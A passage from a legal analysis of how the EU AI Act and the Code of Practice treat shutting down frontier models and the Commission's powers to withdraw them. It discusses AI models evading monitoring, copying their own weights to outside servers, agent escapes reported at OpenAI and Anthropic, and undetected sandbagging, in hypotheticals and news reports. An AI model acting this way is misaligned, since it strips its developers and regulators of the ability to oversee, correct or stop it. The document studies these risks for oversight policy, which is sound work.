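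Academic work on these articles is also recent. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced what it calls the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's model rules. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions on frontier AI have more than one reasonable interpretation. Hannes Bastians and Madalina Nicolai wrote the chapter on Article 55, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) already cites it. Their chapter would be a sensible starting point for a lawyer arguing whether a shutdown duty can be read into the Act.

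### What would count as a breach

The Act does not make it an offence for a provider to lack a shutdown capability. If the AI Office found that a provider could not stop a model that turned out to be dangerous, the Office would have to identify something else that the provider had failed to do.

| What happened | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| The provider gave its agents wide autonomy and never tested whether they could evade its controls | Probably, of the duty to evaluate in point (a) |
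| The provider found a serious risk of losing control and released the model without adequate measures against it | Yes, of the duty to mitigate in point (b) |
| The provider found the same risk and reduced it adequately by containment and monitoring | Probably not |
| A serious incident occurred and the provider did not promptly report it | Yes, of point (c) |
| Thieves took the model because security was poor, and the provider cannot stop their copies | Yes, of point (d), because of the poor security |
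| The provider published the weights after adequately mitigating the risks, and cannot stop downloaded copies | Probably not for that reason alone |
| The Commission requested withdrawal under Article 93 and the provider did not comply | Yes, because it did not carry out the request |

The second case is the most likely route to a fine for a provider that cannot stop its model. The AI Office would have to prove that the provider's measures were inadequate, not just that a shutdown capability would have been better. The most useful evidence could be the provider's risk assessment. If it describes agents that might copy themselves but contains no plan for halting them, the provider will have to explain what else was supposed to limit the damage.

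Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It therefore has to justify its own measures and could not wait for the AI Office to find fault with them.

The hardest case is a provider that tested its model properly, rated the risk of losing control as low, built no shutdown capability and turned out to be wrong. The harm alone would not prove a breach, since recital 115 recognises that a model may cause a serious incident "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks". The AI Office would have to decide whether the original assessment was reasonable given what the provider knew. But under recital 114, providers should assess and mitigate risks *continuously*, so the provider could rely on that assessment only until it had reason to doubt it. If it then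 kept the model running with no adequate way to limit the harm, it would be in breach of point (b) from then on.

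## What the Code of Practice commits its signatories to do

Article 55 leaves providers to judge when a systemic risk has become too great and what to do about it. Most leading American developers have made more definite commitments by signing the Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter allows a signatory to proceed with a model only if the signatory finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. That can amount to a duty to stop a model, but the chapter does not require signatories to build or test a way to stop one.

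### What signing means, and who has signed

The Code came out on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies would have if they proved compliance in other ways.

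The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, written by nine independent experts including Samwald and Bengio, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with Articles 53 and 55. Article 55 lets providers use a code to demonstrate that they comply, but only following European standards gives them a presumption of conformity. CSET therefore overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity".

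The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory had breached Article 55 even if it accepted that the signatory had followed every measure in the Code. This means the law might require a shutdown capability even if the Code does not. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) stated that the absence of a measure from the Code "does not absolve" providers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The final safety chapter has no such sentence, but its warning about conclusive evidence has much the same effect.

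The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies only to signatories with systemic-risk models, and was written on the assumption that just 5 to 15 providers would have such models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

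A company that does not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission how its own methods achieve that. It has not promised to follow any particular measure, but CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour the EU will want from such companies. If Meta kept supplying a model in circumstances where a signatory would have had to withdraw it, the AI Office could not accuse Meta of breaking the Code, but it could ask Meta to explain how its approach protected people just as well.

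### From the framework to the decision

Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing policy on how it assesses and mitigates the systemic risks of its models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company must complete the Framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. It must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The company then applies the Framework to each model.

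**Identifying the risks.** Signatories look for systemic risks of any kind, but they must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as the risk of humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". For each risk, signatories have to write scenarios of how it might come about.

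Under the definition, every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to consider shutdown. A company without a shutdown switch has not necessarily lost control already, though. The causes that the definition names are mostly things a model might do or be, such as deceiving people, copying itself, seeking power or resisting changes to its goals. The definition is evidently meant to cover a model that slips out of human control, rather than a company that never installed the controls. But the chapter also counts a model's "level of human oversight" as a source of risk, so a company that had no means of halting its agents would need to include that gap in its assessment.

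To analyse systemic risks, the company gathers evidence from outside sources, tests the model, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It usually has to bring in independent evaluators. After release it keeps monitoring the model, and if the model is among its most capable, it normally has to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months.

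Under Measure 4.1, a company compares its model's risks with tiers that it sets in its Framework. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what the model can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For some risks the company may use other criteria, but not for the four risks that it must always consider.

The comparison must include a safety margin. If a company sets a loss-of-control tier at a model evading monitoring in 10% of test runs, and testers measure 8%, the true figure could be higher. The testers may have missed some of what the model can do, and customers may later give it better tools. The margin must also allow for people or models getting around the safeguards. With a margin of three percentage points, the company would treat the 8% as 11% and conclude that the model had reached the tier.

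The company chooses both the tier and the margin, so two signatories could test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions. Signatories may also update their Frameworks. They have to record what they changed and why, but the chapter sets no waiting period before a new, looser tier takes effect. CSET considers companies' freedom to choose their own criteria tolerable because they fix them in advance and can't loosen them when a launch is approaching, but this is only partly true. The main deterrent to loosening a tier just before a launch is that the AI Office will see the change.

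Each signatory decides for itself whether to release a model. It must state in its Framework whether governments or other outsiders have a say in the decision, but it doesn't have to give them one. The AI Office doesn't approve the release, but the company must send it a Model Report justifying the decision by the time the model goes on the market. The report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

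### Does Measure 4.2 require signatories to stop?

Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available on the market or using it if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares company policies with the Code, calls this a "go/no-go" decision.

That description fits a launch better than a model already in use. "Proceed" could refer only to new steps, such as training the model further or opening it to more customers. A company that read the word that way might keep an existing model online after finding its risks unacceptable, as long as it took no new steps with the model.

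The rest of the measure makes this reading hard to defend. It lists withdrawal and recall among the possible responses, and a developer can recall a model only after releasing it. Use is also a continuing activity. The glossary's definition covers use "by the Signatory or other actors", so the rule applies to the developer's own staff as well as to customers.

If the risks are not acceptable, or if the company can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must make them acceptable "prior to proceeding". In particular, it must:

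1. keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary";
2. add safety or security mitigations;
3. identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

The words "as necessary" let the company choose the mildest response that works. Tighter licence terms might deal with one risk, while another might require withdrawing the model from all users. But the words qualify only the choice of response, not the opening rule that signatories proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

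Measure 4.2 therefore requires a signatory to stop supplying and using a running model if it finds the model's risks unacceptable and no restriction reduces them straight away. The signatory can't resume until a new assessment comes out better.

The duty's weak point is that it depends on the company's own finding. A company that is slow to reassess a model can try to rely on the favourable finding it made before release. The clause about foreseeable risks limits this tactic, since a company with alarming test results can hardly claim that it did not foresee the risk. But how long it may spend deciding what the results mean is a matter of judgment.

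The measure also suits models supplied to customers better than models used only within the developer. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling all concern a model's supply. If only the developer's staff are using a model, the opening rule still forbids further use, but none of the listed responses describes how to end it. The chapter also does not define withdrawal or recall. Its glossary relies on the Act's definitions, which cover only AI systems.

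A company would not be fined just for breaking Measure 4.2, because the Code is voluntary and the AI Office enforces the Act rather than the Code. The Office would have to show that the company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk under Article 55. That would not be difficult if the company had recorded in its own files that the risk was unacceptable and had still kept the model online.

### What the safety chapter leaves out

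The chapter's recitals call for signatories to interpret it in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, so being unable to stop its model would excuse a signatory no more than it would under Article 55. But the signatory would breach Measure 4.2 only when it had to stop the model and failed. Neither that measure nor any other requires it to have a shutdown capability before then.

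| Part of a shutdown capability | Nearest requirement in the chapter |
|---|---|
| A mechanism that stops every copy the developer controls | A secure register of the devices and locations where the developer stores unreleased model parameters |
| Regular tests of the mechanism | Tests of safety mitigations, in as much depth as the company's reliance on them calls for |
| A time limit for stopping | None; the fixed deadlines concern reports and other documents |
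| A named person who can order a stop | Executives responsible for managing systemic risks and the response to serious incidents |

The register is useful because a company can't switch off copies it has lost track of. But it is a protection against theft, and a company that knows where a copy is stored may still be unable to halt everything running on it.

A company has to evaluate whether its safety mitigations work as planned, including under attack, to the extent that its finding of acceptable risk depends on them. If a company tells the AI Office that a loss-of-control risk is acceptable because it can shut the model down within a minute, it has to test whether it can. A company that doesn't mention shutdown in its justification doesn't have to run this test, so companies that rely on a shutdown capability face stricter requirements under the chapter than companies without one.

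Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations, none of which is a tool for shutting a model down. They include filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. The last example covers emerging techniques, such as defences against a model that can undermine its other safeguards. Such a defence could protect a stop function from interference if the company had built one. The list is only illustrative, so a company may also adopt a shutdown tool as a mitigation.

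A company meets the rules on responsibility if, among other things, it makes suitable executives, such as the head of research or the head of product, responsible for the risks of the activities they run. A different executive, with no responsibility for those activities, has to monitor how they manage the risks. The person in charge of selling a profitable model may therefore also decide whether to halt it. The chapter requires a board committee or independent body to oversee the arrangement, but that oversight is slow to help if agents are already misbehaving.

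Perez sees the Code as treating the ability to stop a model as a matter of design. This view fits the Code's definition of loss of control, which makes that ability something to assess from the beginning. It fits the Code's measures less well, because a signatory can carry out all of them without designing a shutdown mechanism.

### A model that reaches the next tier

A hypothetical example shows how the measures work together. A signatory sells access to a model that carries out long office tasks. Its Framework has the tier described earlier, which begins when the model evades monitoring in 10% of test runs, and a margin of three percentage points. The model evaded monitoring in 2% of runs before release, but in 8% at a routine check in May, after customers had connected it to more tools. Adding the margin brings the figure to 11%, so the model has reached the next loss-of-control tier.

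This alone doesn't make the risk unacceptable. The Framework must outline the mitigations the company would need at each tier. If these are in place and work, the company can record that the risk is still acceptable and carry on. Here, the Framework calls for a second monitoring system, which the engineers need another six weeks to finish.

The test result undermines the justification in the company's Model Report, so the chapter requires the company to update the report and carry out a full assessment within "a reasonable amount of time". The chapter suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, so the full assessment could easily take a month.

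The company can't leave the model running unchanged for that month. It already knows that the model has reached a tier for which the required protection doesn't exist, so it can foresee that it won't find the risk acceptable, and Measure 4.2 requires it to respond now.

If the model evades monitoring only during tasks that last for hours, a limit of ten minutes per task might be enough, and customers could keep using it for short ones. The company would have to withdraw the model unless it had evidence that the limit worked. The company's own engineers would need to follow the same limit, because their work with the model also counts as use. Once the second monitoring system was ready, the company would assess the risk again and could restore full access if it was acceptable. It would then have to share the new Model Report with the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

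The company does not have to file an incident report at any point in this sequence, because Commitment 9 requires reports of serious incidents and a bad test result is not one. The AI Office might therefore first learn about the new tier from the updated Model Report, several weeks after the company did.

Suppose instead that the company acts too late, and on 1 June its staff discover that the model has copied its own weights to a rented server outside the company. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm.

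| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

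The deadlines are presumably in calendar days, since the chapter specifies business days elsewhere. The company has until 6 June to report the copying. If it learns on 3 June that the copy has irreversibly disrupted a water utility, it must report the disruption by 5 June. It must report once it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm, even if it has no proof.

The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, not from when the incident happens. The four days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents would not have counted. A company with poor detection therefore gets more time, although its weak monitoring might itself breach other measures.

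After the first report, the company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report must include what the company has done or intends to do in response. The company could report that it was shutting down every copy it controls, but it could also meet the reporting deadline by writing that it was still investigating, with the model still running. The requirement to stop would come from Measure 4.2, which sets no deadline in days.

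### What the drafts said about removing a model

An earlier draft of the Code contained more on preparation. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, would have required each company's Framework to contain a process for "de-deploying a model" and falling back on another one. This requirement would not have applied to models the company had released openly. Companies would also have had to decide in advance which corrective measures they might take after a serious incident, and explain when they might take them. The draft's examples of good practice for a gradual release included "retaining the ability to restrict access".

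The final chapter contains none of these provisions. The fallback model is a particular loss because it addressed one of the better objections to a sudden shutdown, that hospitals and banks may depend on the model being shut down. With an older, safer model ready to take over, a developer could remove the dangerous one and keep some service going. A developer that had planned the switch would probably also hesitate less before making it.

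But the rule for deciding whether to proceed became stricter. The second draft required companies to describe the conditions under which they would not proceed. The third draft had companies compare the risks with their criteria to "inform" the decision, which left room to weigh other considerations against the result. In the final version, signatories proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

The second draft also defined the risk differently. It called the risk "loss of human oversight" and described it as an inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous AI, without mentioning shutdown. By the final Code, the experts had added shutdown to the definition and removed the process for taking a model out of service.

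The final text doesn't explain the change, but a note on safety mitigations in the second draft may offer a clue. The experts wrote that an "outcome-based approach" was likely to be most effective because a fixed list of measures might become outdated or even counterproductive. That is a good reason not to prescribe a particular kind of switch, but a much weaker one for dropping a plan to remove a model, since the company would have written the plan itself and could have updated it as technology changed.

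The experts who wrote the safety chapter recommended that the Commission review it regularly, for example every two years, and allow emergency updates in rare cases. An update could bring back the process for removing a model, or also require companies to test that process. The third draft noted that signatories would need to sign any update, so a company that disliked a new shutdown measure could presumably decline it.

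### How OpenAI and Anthropic apply the rule

OpenAI had rules of this kind before the Code existed. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

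OpenAI's rule for releases is close to Measure 4.2. The Code is stricter about development, because a signatory may not continue developing a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable, whatever it calls the risk tier. The result can still be the same if OpenAI judges that development below "Critical" carries an acceptable risk, as the Code allows it to do.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* connects these internal rules to the EU's. It serves as the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires, and covers loss of control and the other three risks that signatories must always consider. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document applies the relevant parts to specific legal requirements.

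OpenAI has since made the kind of decision that Measure 4.2 calls for. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests. OpenAI wanted to strengthen its safeguards first, and was also preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework. The pause shows that a developer will sometimes delay its most ambitious project for safety. But it isn't evidence that the company can shut down a model, because it can postpone a planned training run without switching anything off.

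Anthropic published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. When the Code came out, Anthropic described the mandatory frameworks as building on that policy. It has since rewritten the policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, covers recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with external review, and governance. GovAI, a research organisation, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

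A company can make that trade-off in its own policy, but the Code is stricter. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, however often it rewrites its policy. The measure has no exception for a company whose competitors have already released something just as dangerous. A signatory could loosen its acceptance criteria, but it would have to justify them to the AI Office.

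Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework among the public documents that address the EU's Code and similar American laws. The framework is therefore a better guide than the more famous policy to when Anthropic would withdraw a model under the Code.

The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on public scrutiny. A public summary might not show whether the company's full Framework contains a tested plan for halting every copy of a model or no plan at all. The AI Office can check this because it has the unredacted version.

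## How the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled

Signatories of the Code decide for themselves when a model has become too risky to supply. If the Commission thinks a provider has decided wrongly, it can use Articles 90 to 94 of the Act. The steps in these articles range from a warning by outside experts to a request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101. Most of the earlier steps are optional, so in principle the Commission could go straight to the request.

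### Alerts and information requests

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for a scientific panel, whose tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel can send a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate after informing the AI Board, but it is not obliged to act. It can also use these powers without an alert.

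The Commission will usually start by requesting information. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request the documents that a provider has to keep under Articles 53 and 55, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its AI Office could therefore ask how a provider would halt its model, even if no document describes this, because the answer helps to show whether the provider has mitigated the model's systemic risks. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

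The Commission mostly has to rely on the information a model provider sends. According to Orrick's *The EU AI Act*, it cannot directly interview the provider's staff or inspect its offices, although it can do both under the Digital Services Act. But for the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a developer's own chat application, the Office can inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq.

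### Testing the model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can also evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to check compliance, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel, without sending an information request first.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a separate law on procedure adopted on 20 July, sets out the details. Under this regulation, access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs. It may extend to everything the provider's own employees can access.

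Respondents had disagreed about the access proposed in the draft. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, called it "unlimited" in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) and wanted testers to use APIs wherever possible. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk argued in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) that some systemic risks are invisible through an API. Uuk cited the research group METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model without access to the model's internal reasoning and so could not have detected deliberate underperformance.

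Uuk's argument is more convincing for a shutdown capability, because an outside tester using an API can see a model's answers but can't check whether its developer can halt 1,000 copies within a minute. Someone has to watch the developer try it on the machines running those copies.

The two groups also disagreed about a draft provision that let the Commission make a provider switch off any logging that could record the Commission's tests. Uuk welcomed it because a provider that can see the tests could adjust the model to pass them. CCIA Europe objected that providers need logs for the cybersecurity that Article 55 demands. The final regulation still allows this, but only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

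### Dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, access or a measure. The Act sets no minimum length for the dialogue.

During the dialogue before a measure, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to take mitigation measures. Under Article 93(3), the Commission can then make that offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with competition law, where a company can settle an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

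Such a deal could create the express shutdown duty that Chapter V lacks, but only for one company. A provider worried about losing the EU market might offer to build a mechanism that halts every copy of the model under the provider's control within five minutes, test it every quarter and send the results to the AI Office. Once the Commission made the offer binding, the provider would have to do what it had offered. Article 93(3) does not require the Commission to evaluate the model first.

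It is less clear what happens if the provider breaks its commitment. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", which may not cover a commitment that the provider offered. If a provider does not respect binding commitments, the implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen the proceedings it closed. The Commission could then pursue the original breach, or request the promised measure and fine the provider for refusing. Either route would take longer than a direct fine for breaking the commitment.

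### A close reading of Article 93

Article 93(1) lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". The further conditions are uneven.

| Point | What the Commission may request | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| (b) | Measures to mitigate risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level |
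| (c) | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None |

Point (a) covers the documentation duties in Article 53 and Article 54's requirement that providers outside the EU appoint a representative there. It leaves out Article 55, so the Commission cannot use point (a) to request that a provider mitigate a systemic risk or report incidents properly. The Commission can instead fine the provider for breaching Article 55, since Article 101 covers infringements of all the relevant provisions, or use point (b) after an evaluation.

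The omission may be deliberate. Anyone can see whether a document is missing without evaluating the model, but telling a developer how to make a model safer requires some understanding of it, which an evaluation provides. The Commission can therefore request a shutdown capability only as a mitigation measure under point (b), for a particular model that the AI Office has evaluated, so it can't send the same request to every frontier developer as a precaution.

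Read literally, point (c) lets the Commission ask a provider to take a model off the market without first evaluating it, even though the Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask the provider to add a second monitoring system. Point (c) also doesn't require a breach of the Act, or even that the model has systemic risk.

A provider would reply that "necessary and appropriate" is a demanding condition. EU law requires public measures to be proportionate, so a withdrawal is necessary only if a restriction would not be enough, and the Commission will often struggle to show that without an evaluation. The provider could add that it makes little sense to require more evidence for the milder measure than for the harsher one.

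The Commission could fairly reply that taking a model off the market is simple and reversible, and gives everyone time to find out what went wrong. Redesigning the model's safeguards based on a wrong diagnosis could make matters worse. In an emergency, it may therefore be sensible to withdraw a model before evaluating it.

Point (c) seems to require evidence but not necessarily an evaluation, which is only one way to get evidence. If a provider's own incident report describes a model copying itself to outside servers, the Commission has little need to run tests to confirm the danger. If the Commission has only a newspaper article that the provider disputes, a request to withdraw the model would probably not survive a court challenge. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

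### Whether the provider may refuse

A request for a measure under Article 93 is in substance an order, because the European Commission's *Article 101* text allows a fine if the provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply.

National authorities can take a risky AI system off their market themselves under Article 79, but the articles on models contain no equivalent power. If a developer keeps its model online after the Commission requests its withdrawal, the Commission can fine the developer but has no means under Article 93 of cutting off access.

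A provider that thinks the request is unlawful could presumably challenge it in the EU courts immediately, because the request has legal effects. Bringing a case does not suspend the request, so the provider would have to comply while the case continued unless it persuaded the court to order a suspension. The provider could instead refuse, wait to be fined and challenge the fine. This is risky because the Court of Justice can increase the fine as well as reduce or cancel it.

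Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, the general law on policing products. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment before taking it. In urgent cases, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

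### How large the fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the higher of (0.03 × annual turnover) and €15 million

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

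The percentage sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Below that, the cap is €15 million, because Article 101, unlike Article 99, has no lower cap for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory face a fine larger than its annual sales, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

The same maximum applies to ignoring an information request, refusing access for an evaluation, refusing to carry out a measure and breaching the Act's other rules for models. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1%. Christoph calculates that a 3% fine would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and notes that the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6%.

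Whether €600 million would deter a company with a turnover of €20 billion depends on how much the model earns in Europe. If it earns €2 billion a year there, the fine equals less than four months of those sales. The usual remedy is a periodic penalty, which grows for as long as the company disobeys. Uuk pointed out that Article 101 and the draft regulation both mention periodic penalties, but neither sets out when the Commission can impose them or how high they can go. The final regulation doesn't either, and mentions them only in its rules on time limits. The Commission could presumably repeat its request and fine the company for a second refusal, but it would have to go through the procedure again.

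Under that procedure, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft set a minimum of 14 days, and CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks. The provider can then see the Commission's file, with protections for other companies' secrets. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

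### How fast the Commission could act in an emergency

Suppose a provider tells the AI Office that criminals are using its newest model to break into hospital networks, and that it does not intend to take the model offline.

| Step | Normally | In this emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel | Optional | Skipped |
| Information request | The Commission sets the deadline | Skipped, if the provider's report is clear enough |
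| Evaluation | Required only for mitigation measures under point (b) | Skipped |
| Structured dialogue | Optional | Skipped, or a phone call |
| Hearing | At least ten working days | After the request |
| Request to withdraw the model | Two weeks later at the earliest | Possible the same day |

The law therefore allows the Commission to make a request within hours, but forcing a reluctant provider to comply would take longer. A provider has 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, so one that refused would face no fine for at least three weeks, and in practice probably for months.

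Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures by decision, including keeping a model off the market, if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the Act appears at first sight to have been broken. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, so the Commission has had this power since then.

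CCIA Europe argued in April that this power was unlawful and that the Commission should drop it. An implementing regulation can only fill in the details of the law it implements, and according to CCIA Europe, the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation allow interim measures only against AI *systems*. The objection is serious because the two provisions on which the Commission based its regulation let it set out how evaluations and fining proceedings work, but neither mentions interim orders. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, has an article that expressly covers them.

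The Commission could answer that the regulation only combines its existing powers to request a withdrawal under Article 93 and to act before a hearing in urgent cases under Article 94. That answer has weaknesses, because an order goes further than a request and Article 5(3) adds its own test. CCIA Europe also complained that the draft gave providers no right to be heard about interim measures. The final Article 5(3) does not include one either, but Article 94 of the Act should still apply, since an implementing regulation can't take away a right that the Act grants.

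Uuk supported the power but thought it too narrow. The draft did not expressly cover models already in use, and it allowed interim measures only before the Commission opened formal proceedings, a limit that Uuk called arbitrary. The final version changed neither point. The word "including" leaves room for measures against a model already in use, but the limit on timing is harder to avoid through interpretation. Once the Commission has opened proceedings against a provider, it seems to lose this route to interim measures, just when it is likely to know most about the danger.

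Article 101 expressly allows a fine for refusing a measure requested under Article 93, but does not mention interim measures. A provider that disobeyed an interim order could argue that the Act provides no fine for doing so, which would make the order weaker than a request. In an emergency, the Commission would be in a stronger legal position if it used Article 93 and held the hearing afterwards. It could also order interim measures, but should not rely on them alone.

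### What the Commission has done since August

Sources disagree about when the Commission first used its new powers. Mondaq dates the first information requests to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already been sent requests, and Mätzler's law firm represents model providers. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (Boursorama, 2026) places that post on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

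The AI Office called each letter a "Simple request for information". For AI systems, according to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request and risks a fine only if it answers and misleads the authority. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any Article 91 request, so a provider that ignores a letter can be fined despite its title. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler.

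When Regnier spoke on 11 September of recalling models, the Commission had therefore gone no further than asking questions. Regnier reserved recall for "extreme cases". Article 93 does not contain that condition, but using the power only in such cases fits its requirement that a measure be necessary. Regnier also said it was "high time" for the providers to get their models under control. Cornelißen reports that on 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to and was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

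At first the Commission would not name the companies it had written to. In October Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

The AI Office sent both companies further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission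 had the companies' answers by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet requested that any provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

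Formal proceedings would not bring a withdrawal much closer. Under the implementing regulation, they serve to decide on a fine, and the Commission can request a withdrawal without opening them. They would, however, test whether the Act applies to the incidents, which happened during internal testing. Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about this. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment despite the exemption for research. The wording of Article 55(1)(b) supports that approach because it covers risks from a model's development.

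### Whether the AI Office has enough people

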